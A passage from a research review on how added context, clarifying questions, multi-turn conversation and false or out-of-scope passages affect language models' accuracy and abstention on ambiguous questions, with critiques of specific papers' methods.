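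These scores are a poor guide to how many answers became correct. The similarity measure compares the meaning of an answer with that of the reference answer, so the wrong answer "Busch Stadium" probably gets considerable credit when the reference is "State Farm Stadium". A small rise in the average could come from a few corrected answers or from many wrong answers that became slightly more similar to the reference.

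The prompts also differed in more than the added context. The prompt for writing context gave the date as January 2018, and the rewording prompt included an instruction to give the year as 2018 where necessary. The plain prompt had no date. Because AmbigQA's answers date from that period, the date alone could account for some of the gain on questions such as "When does the new *Family Guy* season come out?" No experiment tested the effect of adding only the date.

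Keluskar and colleagues report that 879 of their 1,000 questions had only one listed answer. Most of the average comes from these questions, so the effect on truly ambiguous questions could be larger or smaller than the average.

### Stating when each answer applies

A model that can't tell which reading of a question the user intends can answer several readings and say when each answer holds. In *CondAmbigQA*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) call these qualifications *conditions*. Their example is "When did the US leave the gold standard?" The answer is 1933 if the user means the end of domestic convertibility, 1968 if they mean the end of the requirement to back the currency with gold reserves, and 1971 if they mean the end of international convertibility.

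Li and colleagues built a set of 2,000 questions originally from AmbigQA. GPT-4o drafted conditions, answers and citations from Wikipedia passages, and annotators reviewed them. The drafts needed no changes for 40% of the questions at first, and for 85% after two more rounds of feedback.

They then tested eight models in three ways, providing passages each time. In the first, the model answered normally. In the second, it wrote its own conditions and answered under each of them. In the third, it answered under conditions from the dataset. A model judge scored the answers from 0 to 1.

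| Model | No conditions | Own conditions | Conditions from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GLM4-Plus | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Average of all eight | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The paper reports average gains of 11.75% from the models' own conditions and a further 7.15% from the dataset's. These figures are points on the judge's scale multiplied by 100, not increases in the share of correct answers.

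The quality of the conditions seems to matter. GPT-4o did almost as well with conditions it generated itself as with the dataset's, but most smaller models did noticeably better with the dataset's. For example, whether Kansas City or St. Louis is bigger depends on whether the question is about the cities themselves, where Kansas City has more people, or their metropolitan areas, where St. Louis does. Gemma 2's condition was instead about the influence of both cities in their metropolitan areas, which doesn't help anyone choose between the answers.

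Passages without conditions helped little on this test. GPT-4o scored 0.25 with neither and 0.26 with passages alone, and Qwen 2.5 scored lower with passages than without. Differences between the prompts make it hard to be sure why, though the result looks like further evidence that facts can't replace a clear reading of the question. In the normal prompt, Li and colleagues asked the model to answer the question, while in the prompt for writing conditions they asked for up to five conditions with an answer to each. The reference contained several answers, and the judge had instructions to penalise omissions heavily, so a model could score badly for giving one correct answer when it hadn't been asked for more. Li and colleagues would have needed to ask for several answers without conditions to separate the effect of the conditions from the effect of requesting more answers.

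There are other reasons for caution. GPT-4o helped write the reference answers, so they may favour its style. Li and colleagues checked the judge against human ratings on only 20 examples, although the correlation for answer quality was high, at 0.83. They also tried the method with GPT-4o on 948 questions from ALCE-ASQA, where the score rose from 0.374 to 0.471. This is encouraging, but it is not independent confirmation, because they drew their own questions from the same collection.

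The model lists the possibilities and the user picks one, so whatever the size of the gain, the model is no better at knowing what the user meant. Listing them may be especially useful when people don't realise their question is ambiguous, as with the *Harry Potter* release date, because the conditions show them a distinction they might not have thought to mention.

### Learning the intended task from examples

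Examples can also show which reading is intended. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced AmbiBench, an early test of ambiguous tasks rather than ambiguous questions. A model had to label sentences X or Y by working out from labelled examples which feature determined the label. "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location, so if it is labelled X, either feature could be the reason. If "The researcher is in the meadow" is labelled Y, the label must depend on the animal, since both sentences have an outdoor location.

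When an instruction named the feature, people answered almost perfectly and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 came close, but most of the other models did poorly. When the labelled examples were the only clue to the feature, text-davinci-002 did better than the human participants over a series of 20 examples. Every model still fell well short of an ideal learner, which would answer perfectly as soon as the examples made the task clear.

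An older model matched text-davinci-002 after further training on 272 ambiguous sets of examples, but training on similar, unambiguous sets did not improve it. Using context to choose between readings therefore seems to be a skill that models can learn separately from the task itself. The models are now very old, and the tasks were deliberately simple.

### When the user supplies the reading

The most direct way to learn which meaning a user intended is to ask them. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides clarifying questions for 5,653 ambiguous questions, to test whether a model uses the reply to find the right answer. InstructGPT wrote the clarifying questions and people revised them where necessary.

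In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in conversations of up to ten turns. They split 1,142 AmbigQA questions into 3,649 cases, each with one intended reading, and used software to simulate the user. If the model asked about a detail that mattered, the simulated user supplied it. If the model answered under the wrong reading, the simulated user corrected the mistake. If the model asked a question unrelated to the intended reading, the simulated user told it to use its best judgment.

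Without special instructions, the models usually answered before asking for clarification. Only about 32% of GPT-5.4's conversations had no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was similar. After the corrections, GPT-5.4 answered 63.5% of cases correctly, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 65.1%, and the smaller Phi-4 answered 34.3%. Dutta and colleagues attribute the gap to the smaller models' weaker knowledge, which corrections about a question's meaning do not improve.

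They also tried several ways of deciding when GPT-5.4 should ask:

| Strategy | Accuracy | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 63.5% | 0.81 | 1.90 |
| Ask when the question is ambiguous | 59.8% | 0.28 | 4.20 |
| INTENT-SIM | 62.0% | 0.86 | 1.85 |
| Prompt refined on sample conversations | 64.7% | 0.68 | 2.10 |

Telling GPT-5.4 to ask clarifying questions cut its wrong assumptions by about two thirds, but it more than doubled the length of the conversations and didn't improve accuracy. The conversations were longer partly because the model repeated questions and asked about things the user had already settled. INTENT-SIM, which asks a clarifying question when the simulated replies to it vary enough, led to slightly more wrong assumptions than using no strategy. The refined prompt gave a better balance, although Dutta and colleagues developed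 it on conversations from the same datasets.

Asking first probably helps more in ordinary use than these similar accuracies suggest, provided the model asks about the right detail. In this test, the model learns the intended reading either before its first answer or after a wrong one, and the simulated user notices every wrong assumption. A real user who asks when the *Harry Potter* film came out and receives the date of the London premiere may accept it without realising that it answers a different question.

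Clarification helps most when the added context identifies the user's intended reading and that reading differs from the model's default. The context can be very short. Workers who wrote AmbigQA's rewrites often added only a year or another number. A long passage may help less, because it can describe every reading without showing which one the user wants. Identifying the right reading is not enough if the model lacks the corresponding answer, as did the one that had information only about the 2016 *Jungle Book* film.

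## Context placed before the question, written into it or spread over a conversation

A baseball fan who asks a model where the Cardinals play can specify the baseball team before the question, in the question, or in a follow-up message after the model names the wrong stadium. All three give the model the same information about which Cardinals the fan means, but experiments that keep the information roughly constant and change only how it arrives have found large differences in accuracy.

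### Rewriting the question

Majurski and Matuszek (2026), in *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, compared answer-free context placed before a question with the same context worked into the question. They used fifteen sets of questions that come with relevant passages, including chemistry and biology questions from a very difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam. The experiment had four steps:

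1. A model, gpt-oss-120b, removed the answer from each passage and changed as little else as possible.
2. A second model used the passage to rewrite the question, filling in background and stating assumptions. Three models did this separately, so each question had three rewrites.
3. gpt-oss-120b then acted as a judge and compared each rewrite with the original. Majurski and Matuszek discarded rewrites that had drifted too far from the original question or answer, and rewrites that gave away more of the answer than the original did.
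4. Finally, 19 models, the newest from August 2025, answered the original question alone, the original question with the answer-free passage before it, and the rewritten question with no passage.

Placing the passage before the question produced no consistent gain. But models scored 13.0 percentage points higher on average on the rewritten questions than on the originals, and 13.5 points higher than on the originals with the passage. On the subset of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 13.9% to 37.2%.

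Combining the two methods did not produce a larger gain. With the passage placed before both versions, the rewritten question beat the original by only 8.8 points. Judging by the averages, adding the passage lowered the rewritten question's score by almost five points, although rewriting lowered scores on fewer datasets when the passage was included.

The advantage of rewriting over prepending came from the simpler factual questions. On Humanity's Last Exam and four sets of model-generated questions based on recent documents, rewriting did not consistently beat prepending. GPT-5 mini's 23-point gain is for the rewritten question over the bare original. Much of that gain probably came from the information in the passage, and the model might have done about as well with the passage in front of the question.

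Majurski and Matuszek suggest that the full passage helps with questions that require more reasoning. But these five sets are also the only ones released after the models' training cutoff. The models may have seen the older questions and their source passages in training, and a rewrite that borrows words from the passage could then help them recall the answer. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

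They also measured how similar each question was to its passage, using a model that represents the meaning of text as numbers. Similarity and accuracy both rose in 222 of 243 combinations of model and dataset. This is weak evidence that greater similarity improves accuracy, because a question rewritten from a passage will almost always be closer to that passage, whether or not the closeness helps.

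In a final experiment, the answering model had to rewrite and answer the question in a single pass, with the answer-free passage available, and the gain disappeared. Majurski and Matuszek conclude that rewriting and answering need to be separate steps.

### What the rewriting model knew

The rewriting models had the correct answer in their prompts, which seriously weakens this conclusion. Majurski and Matuszek instructed them never to reveal it, but the answer still indicated which reading the question's writer had in mind.

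Their own example shows how this can matter. The original question is what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals. A reasonable reply might describe the lasers' design, purpose or wavelength. Once the answer is cut from the passage, the only information left about the lasers is that they use these crystals. Yet the rewritten question is which part of the electromagnetic spectrum the lasers operate in. The rewriting model most likely took this detail from the correct answer. The rewrite narrows the possibilities to a short list that includes infrared, visible and ultraviolet light, though it doesn't state the answer.

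In the mixture formula, the correct answer has leaked into the choice of reading. The answering model still has to supply the fact, but the rewritten question already identifies which fact is needed. In the earlier example, 60 of every 100 people who ask about the Cardinals mean the football team. A rewriting model that always chose football would be right for those 60, but one with access to each person's correct answer can name the right team for all 100.

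The "giveaway" filter only partly answers this objection. The judge rated, from 1 to 10, how far a question contained the information needed to answer it, and Majurski and Matuszek discarded any rewrite that scored higher than its original. This should catch a rewrite that mentions infrared light, but it is much less likely to catch one that mentions only the spectrum, because neither version of the question contains the answer. Rewrites that tied with the original also passed. The checks were also not fully independent, because gpt-oss-120b judged the questions, edited the passages and was one of the three rewriting models.

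Majurski and Matuszek argue that the comparison with prepending is fair because the rewriting model used the same passage, which did not contain the answer. They overlook that the rewriting model was also given the correct answer, while the answering model was not.

The single-pass experiment doesn't resolve the problem. Majurski and Matuszek describe its prompt as a lightly modified version of the rewriting prompt, but the paper's appendix doesn't include it. The answering model almost certainly did not have the correct answer, since a model given the answer could have copied it and scored close to 100%. If so, the experiment both combined the steps and took the answer away from the model doing the rewriting. The second change alone could explain why the gain disappeared.

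A clean test would hide the answer from the rewriting model. One model would remove the answer from the passages, and another, given only the question and the edited passage, would rewrite the question. The answering models would then get the same questions in every format, including the single-pass one. To help explain any gain, the test could also include rewrites made without a passage, which would show how much comes from clearer wording, and rewrites by a model given the answer, which would show how much comes from the leak. Passages from searches that failed to find the answer would be more realistic than edited ones, because a failed search rarely returns the right passage with one fact missing.

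The gain in such a test would probably be smaller. In Keluskar and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o wrote its own context without seeing the answers, and this produced only about 30% of the gain from human rewrites.

### A request in one message or in several

People often reveal what they want over several messages instead of writing one complete request. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They split about 600 complete instructions into short pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying databases and solving school math problems.

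In one of the math problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give the rate, the target and the melting. The correct answer is five hours, because Jay gains a net 12 snowballs an hour. A model that answers before the message about melting might give three hours, and that wrong answer then becomes part of the context for its later replies.

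GPT-4o mini simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per message, whichever best fitted the conversation. Each conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. Laban and colleagues scored each conversation by its best answer, which favours the split version because the tested model can make several attempts.

When Laban and colleagues split instructions into pieces and spread them over a conversation, models performed 39% worse on average than with the original instruction. To check whether splitting the instructions had lost information, they also gave the models all the pieces as a list in one message. Scores were then 95.1% as high as with the original instruction, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over a conversation. The two models that reason at length before replying, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, had similar losses to the others.

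Spreading the instruction over a conversation reduced the models' consistency more than their ability to do the task. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times, taking the 90th percentile of the scores as a good run and the 10th as a bad one. Good runs scored 16% lower in conversation than with the full instruction, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points.

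Lowering the temperature didn't fix this. Setting it to zero reduced GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the model received a complete instruction, but the gap remained around 30 points in conversation, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Models are not perfectly deterministic at zero temperature, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

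Splitting the information over two messages was enough to cause a large loss of consistency. In an experiment with 31 complex instructions, GPT-4o's gap was 19 points with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight. The change from one message to two might be smaller for simpler instructions.

The simulated conversations are harder than real ones in some ways and easier in others. Real users rarely reveal exactly one new detail per message, but they also change their minds, misunderstand replies and leave out information altogether. Laban and colleagues think their figures probably underestimate the problem in ordinary use. They tested only tasks with fairly definite solutions, so their results may not apply to creative writing.

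### Tests on newer models

Newer models still lose accuracy, though somewhat less. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban and his team had repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss fell from 39% to 33%. Results improved most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, a different team from the one behind *CondAmbigQA*, tested five models on the same six kinds of task. All five did worse in conversation:

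| Model | Loss in conversation (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

These losses are in points on a 100-point scale, so they are not directly comparable with the percentages above. GPT-4o's average score fell by about 28 points in the original study and 19 in this one. Since the model is nominally the same, the difference probably comes from changes to the test, such as a temperature of zero. Comparisons within one test are therefore safer. In this test, GPT-5.6 Luna's loss was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest loss.

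*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) reports a similar test with retrieval. It covered ten models and seven search methods on 750 questions that require several linked facts. On average, answers scored 11.7% lower in conversation when the search used all the user's messages so far, and 16.3% lower when it used only the latest one. The gap between good and bad runs grew by 47%.

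Retrieval adds another way for split requests to fail, because rewording a question changes what the search finds. Handa and Azad separated this effect from the effect of the conversation itself by also testing all the pieces in a single message. With a standard keyword search, the share of supporting passages among the top five results fell from 45.6% for the original question to 18.6% for the combined pieces. Searching again after every message recovered some of the missing passages. But better searching alone would not solve the problem, because even when the search had found all the supporting passages for both versions of a question, answers from the conversation scored 11.6 points lower on a 100-point scale of overlap with the reference answer.

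One model, Gemma 4 31B, lost only 0.7 points on average in these conversations, so large losses are not inevitable. But the gap between its good and bad runs nearly doubled, which an average score does not show.

When scores drop later in a conversation, the conversation itself may not be the cause. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. But the follow-ups were different tasks. The judge also did not have access to earlier tool results, so it may have marked down answers that correctly reused those results.

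### A model's own replies become context

In a conversation, the added context includes the model's earlier replies as well as the user's messages. Laban and colleagues found that models often answer too early, guess the missing details and keep relying on those guesses after the user has supplied the real details. Long replies make this worse because they tend to contain more assumptions. Models also give too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between.

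If forgetting were the only problem, repeating the user's information should solve it. Laban and colleagues tested this on four of the six tasks, with these average scores:

| How the information arrived | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier ones each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
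| One piece per message, then all of them in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contains everything in the one-message version, and the model is also told that its earlier solutions were wrong. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it received the same list at the start. The earlier turns seem to have hurt performance even after the model had all the information. Warning models at the start that a conversation would probably be incomplete and take several turns improved performance by only about 1%.

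Handa and Azad got better results from restating the earlier messages. This could bring performance back to the single-message level with search methods that first have a model extract names or keywords from the question, but it recovered only part of the loss with the others.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of earlier replies more directly. In completed conversations, they kept the user's messages, replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only slightly, from 55.0 to 57.7, but many individual results improved or worsened. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the replacement fixed 303 of 595 failed conversations and made 195 of 1,329 successful ones fail.

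Removing the replies raised scores by 22 points on tasks that required issuing commands to other software but lowered them by 13 points on coding tasks, perhaps because earlier code is often worth keeping. In a subset of 264 conversations, replacing the replies with filler of the same length raised scores by 6.8 points, almost exactly as much as the single word did, so the benefit did not come from shortening the conversation.

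Some of the individual changes may be due to chance. Li and colleagues also replaced single replies, then ran 60 of the most influential replacements twice more. Even at temperature zero, 17 of the 60 did not have the same kind of effect every time. Measuring how removing a conversation's history affects a single item therefore requires repeated runs and a comparison with reruns of the unchanged conversation.

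Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop in performance to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it, rather than to a lack of ability. This fits with the same models doing well when they receive all the information at once. Their method for closing the gap significantly reduced the drop. But misreading the user's messages can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues changed many outcomes without altering those messages.

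Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one and put all their requirements in the first message. The user can ask the model to summarize those requirements, but should check that the summary contains only what they asked for. Otherwise the model's mistaken assumptions may carry over into the new conversation, where they look like the user's instructions.

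### Moving later information to the start

Naik and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo questions from six datasets and supplied clarifications when its first response didn't resolve the question. They then put the information from the second and third turns into the initial context and measured how many questions the model could answer immediately.

The table shows three of the datasets. ShARC has questions about rules, such as who can claim a benefit, and MedDialog has conversations between patients and doctors.

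| Dataset | Turns of information | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 1 | 1% | 36% | 63% |
| | 2 | 0% | 31% | 69% |
| | 3 | 0% | 22% | 78% |
| ShARC | 1 | 28% | 61% | 11% |
| | 2 | 2% | 38% | 60% |
| | 3 | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| MedDialog | 1 | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| | 2 | 21% | 61% | 18% |
| | 3 | 18% | 56% | 26% |

Naik and colleagues found that accuracy rose with each turn of information on all six datasets. They put the extra information into the initial context, which is closer to giving a model all the pieces in one message than to revealing them one at a time. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the losses that Laban and colleagues found.

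In the medical conversations, the share of incomplete questions fell sharply while the share of ambiguous ones rose from 8% to 61%. Naik and colleagues attribute this to patients' subjective descriptions, which can still have several interpretations after more context arrives. But their labeling method suggests another explanation. Without an all-knowing oracle to consult, they counted a question as incomplete if the model asked for more information, and as ambiguous if the model answered and the person then had to correct or qualify the answer. The shift therefore means that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly stopped asking questions and started giving answers that needed correction, which could be worse for a patient than another question. Wikipedia passages had a similar effect in Su and Cardie's tests.

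The gains in accuracy may also be too high because, as in Majurski and Matuszek's experiment, the person who wrote the clarifications could have known the answer. One AmbigNQ question was about the first representative government in the Western world. When the model answered Ancient Greece, the person replied that the government began in 509 BC, and the model changed its answer to the Roman Republic. Someone who needed to ask the question would probably not know that date.

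*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests newer models on real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. The conversation may account for only part of this drop, because patients' later questions may be harder than their first. Researchers could measure that part by asking each follow-up again in a new conversation, with the necessary details from earlier messages written into it.

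## Context that is incomplete, off target or false

A search for the football Cardinals' stadium might return an article that never mentions a stadium, one about where the team played in the 1990s, or one that names the wrong city. In the experiments on split conversations, users supplied true details about the right subject. Search results and pasted documents are often false or off topic, and the model has to detect when they are.

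### What makes context sufficient

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given that context. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born. Context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so software can apply it while a system is running, when nobody has that answer. A false passage can therefore be sufficient. For example, "The football team plays at Busch Stadium" gives a definite but wrong answer to a question about the football team.

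A model may have to combine several facts, but the context must contain every link between them. The fact that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born. Adding that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York would settle it.

An ambiguous passage is sufficient only if it contains enough information to choose between the possible answers. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in France and another in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the passage sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France.

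To be sufficient for an ambiguous question, the context must show which reading is meant and answer the question under that reading. Joren and colleagues' example is hard to reconcile with this rule. The question is what sport Mia plays, and the passage describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. They count the passage as sufficient because it has an answer for either Mia, but it doesn't show which Mia the user means.

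Their later analysis follows the rule rather than the example. For a question about the spouse of a cast member of the film *King of the Mountain*, they treat a passage that lists many cast members as insufficient because it doesn't specify which one. The Mia example makes sense if the model can give both answers and say when each applies, as in *CondAmbigQA*, but the rule is the better guide if the model has to give a single answer.

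### Wrong answers with sufficient context, correct answers without it

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label contexts as sufficient or insufficient. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples, compared with 81% for checking whether the correct answer appeared in the text. The researchers then applied the labels to three sets of questions. In FreshQA, which has questions whose answers change over time and web pages chosen by hand, 77% of contexts were sufficient. In Musique and HotpotQA, where many questions require combining facts, fewer than half were sufficient.

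The table shows the share of correct answers with sufficient context, followed by the share with insufficient context.

| Model | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89% / 41% | 83% / 50% | 68% / 49% |
| GPT-4o | 89% / 44% | 83% / 61% | 72% / 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% / 33% | 74% / 40% | 67% / 38% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 28% / 7% | 23% / 10% | 64% / 38% |

Even with sufficient context, the three strongest models failed to answer 11% to 33% of the questions correctly. Some of these failures came from reference answers that conflicted with the source. In others, the model had all the facts but combined them incorrectly or made an arithmetic mistake. Often the cause was unclear.

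These models date from 2024, but newer models still make errors when given sufficient context. In *VELD-QA*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models images of the pages needed to answer questions about charts, tables and complex layouts. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 81.7%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 80.2%. Much of the difficulty lies in reading the images. On questions about tables in financial reports, adding a typed copy of the tables raised GPT-5.4's score from 27.7% to 68.5%. Current models may therefore have much less trouble with ordinary text passages.

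With insufficient context, the three strongest models of 2024 still gave many correct answers. Joren and colleagues put the range at 35–62%, though Claude's 33% on FreshQA falls just below it. They found several reasons:

- **Guessing:** A yes-or-no question gives even a model that knows nothing a 50% chance.
- **Completing a partial answer:** One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The passage lists actresses but not their roles in the series, which the model has to know.
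- **Choosing the right reading:** A passage may clarify an ambiguous question without answering it, or the model may simply guess the intended reading.
- **Prior knowledge:** The model may know the answer without any passage. Joren and colleagues think this explains most of the correct answers, although some remained after they excluded questions that the model could answer unaided.

The 35–62% range probably overstates how useful incomplete passages are, partly because models can answer many of the standard questions from memory or by guessing. On the 115 examples with human labels, which depended more on the passages, the same three models answered 10–23% correctly when the context was insufficient.

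### When models abstain

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained less often when given passages. The share of questions on which they abstained fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may make a model more confident, even if the text doesn't contain the answer.

However, some of the drop is justified. Gemini's 100% abstention rate comes from FreshQA, where declining to answer from memory is reasonable because the answers keep changing. With the passages added, a model that answered whenever the context was sufficient and declined otherwise would have abstained on about 23% of the questions. An overall rate doesn't show whether a model abstains on the right questions.

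*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests models on questions they should decline. It restricts retrieval to a March 2025 copy of a wiki about the video game *Minecraft* and uses 300 generated questions about items and features documented later. One is how much protection copper horse armor gives, when the available pages describe only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. The average rate at which 27 models acknowledged that they lacked the answer rose from 17.1% without retrieval to 56.4% after one search. This doesn't contradict the fall in abstention among the 2024 models, because their rates also include questions that the passages made answerable.

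When models could request up to two more searches, the rate fell to 46.4%, undoing part of the gain, while accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed. For example, after one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching again, it answered with information about a different creature, the Magma Cube. Neither newer nor larger models were reliably better at abstaining. Some models asserted that copper horse armor doesn't exist, which Thakur and colleagues count as a failure because the models had no way of knowing that.

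Passages can also make a model abstain too often. In *MuninAI* (2026), adding a fixed set of retrieved abstracts raised Qwen3.8's abstention rate from 4.0% to 49.8% and lowered its score. When the search missed the relevant document, the model treated the question as unanswerable instead of trying to answer from memory. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), most models abstained appropriately when a passage was incomplete, but they often made up answers to ambiguous questions that looked answerable from general knowledge. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to abstain even with sufficient information.

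### Combining sufficiency with confidence

A system could abstain whenever its context is insufficient, but it would then lose the correct answers that models give anyway. Joren and colleagues instead combine the sufficiency label with the model's confidence:

1. A separate, fairly small model labels the context as sufficient or insufficient.
2. The answering model estimates the chance that its answer is correct. Open models produce 20 answers and then judge repeatedly whether an answer is right. Commercial models, which cost more to query, state their two likeliest answers with a probability for each.
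3. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, turns the label and the confidence into one score for how likely the answer is to be wrong.
4. The system abstains if the risk is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose a model is 70% confident in two answers, one with sufficient context and one without. A system that uses only confidence has to treat them alike. A system that also uses a label for whether the context is sufficient can give the first answer and withhold the second. It can still give an answer with insufficient context if the model is, say, 95% confident.

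A stricter threshold lowers the share of questions the system answers but should raise its accuracy on them. Joren and colleagues compared methods when they answered equal shares of the questions. On HotpotQA, adding the label improved Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by more than 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions, and Gemma's by more than 10% at the strictest thresholds. On Musique, the label made no difference to Gemma, which got most answers wrong with or without it.

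Training a model to abstain is harder to control. In another experiment, Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 Musique questions after changing 400 of the answers to "I don't know", all for questions with insufficient context. The model's abstention rate on test questions then fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Some later models trained for abstention do abstain more, but they also decline answerable questions. In the *Minecraft* test, such training raised one small model's rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, and the model then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

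### True facts about something else

A passage can give a clear and true answer to a slightly different question. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, compared this kind of out-of-scope context with false context that supports the same wrong answer. One of their 959 questions asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1997:

| Context | Date it gives | Wage it gives |
|---|---|---|
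| Correct | January 1, 1997 | $4.25 |
| True but out-of-scope | January 1, 1998 | $5.15 |
| False | January 1, 1997 | $5.15 |

Other questions involve a different place or two things with the same name. One is about the 2010 population of Adams Township in Clinton County, Ohio, which was 2,091, but its out-of-scope passage describes the Adams Township in Coshocton County, which had 790 people. This question isn't ambiguous because it names the county, so a careful reader can tell that the passage is about a different township. An ambiguous question would lack the detail needed to notice the mismatch.

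Each question had five options: the correct answer, the wrong answer that both misleading passages support, two other wrong answers, and "Insufficient information". Wang and colleagues tested six open models and scored each one on the 388 to 512 questions it had answered correctly without context. A switch to the wrong answer that the passage supports therefore suggests that the passage misled the model, though selecting questions this way raises statistical problems.

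| Context | Correct | Matching wrong answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope alone | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% |
| False alone | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% |
| Out-of-scope and correct | 98.8% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |
| False and correct | 77.1% | 21.0% | 1.7% |

It is sometimes reasonable for a model to follow the false passage, because it contains a direct claim about the right place and date, and a user may well have better information than the model has. The out-of-scope passage contains no claim about 1997. The 1998 wage is at most weak evidence about the wage a year earlier, though it might sway a model with low confidence in its answer.

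Some of the models' original answers were probably lucky guesses. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on a sample of 200 questions, using only those that a model answered correctly with the options in three different orders. With these more stable answers, the rate of matching wrong answers fell from 27.7% to 18.4% for out-of-scope context and from 71.1% to 55.3% for false context, so both kinds still misled models, but less often.

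### Adding the correct passage

The correct passage nearly eliminated the errors from out-of-scope context because the two passages are compatible. One gives Nebraska's wage for 1997 and the other for 1998, so a model only has to match the date in the question. A false passage and the correct one give different answers for the date in the question, and nothing in them shows which to believe.

In that situation, the order of the passages made a large difference. Models chose the matching wrong answer 3.9% of the time when the correct passage came first and 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first, even though they had given the correct answer from memory. With an out-of-scope passage, the order hardly mattered, and the rates were 0.5% and 1.4%.

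Search systems usually list passages by rank, so a false passage at the top could outweigh a correct one below it. In the test, both passages came after the question, so the first may have had more influence because it came first or because it was closer to the question. A test with the question at the end would separate the two explanations. In the meantime, a system could catch many of these errors by asking each question twice with the passages in opposite orders, because the answer would often change.

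### Recognising a mismatch

Models may follow an out-of-scope passage because they don't notice that it is about something else. To test this, Wang and colleagues took the sample of 200 questions and asked the models, in separate requests, whether each passage applied to the question. The models recognised only 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages, although every passage stated its date, place or subject.

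Models made fewer errors when they recognized that an out-of-scope passage didn't apply, but they still made some. They chose the wrong answer that matched the passage 66.1% of the time when they had wrongly judged the passage applicable, and 20.3% of the time when they had correctly judged that it didn't apply. OLMo 2 13B accounts for much of the second figure, with a rate of 62.3% compared with an average of about 12% for the other five models.

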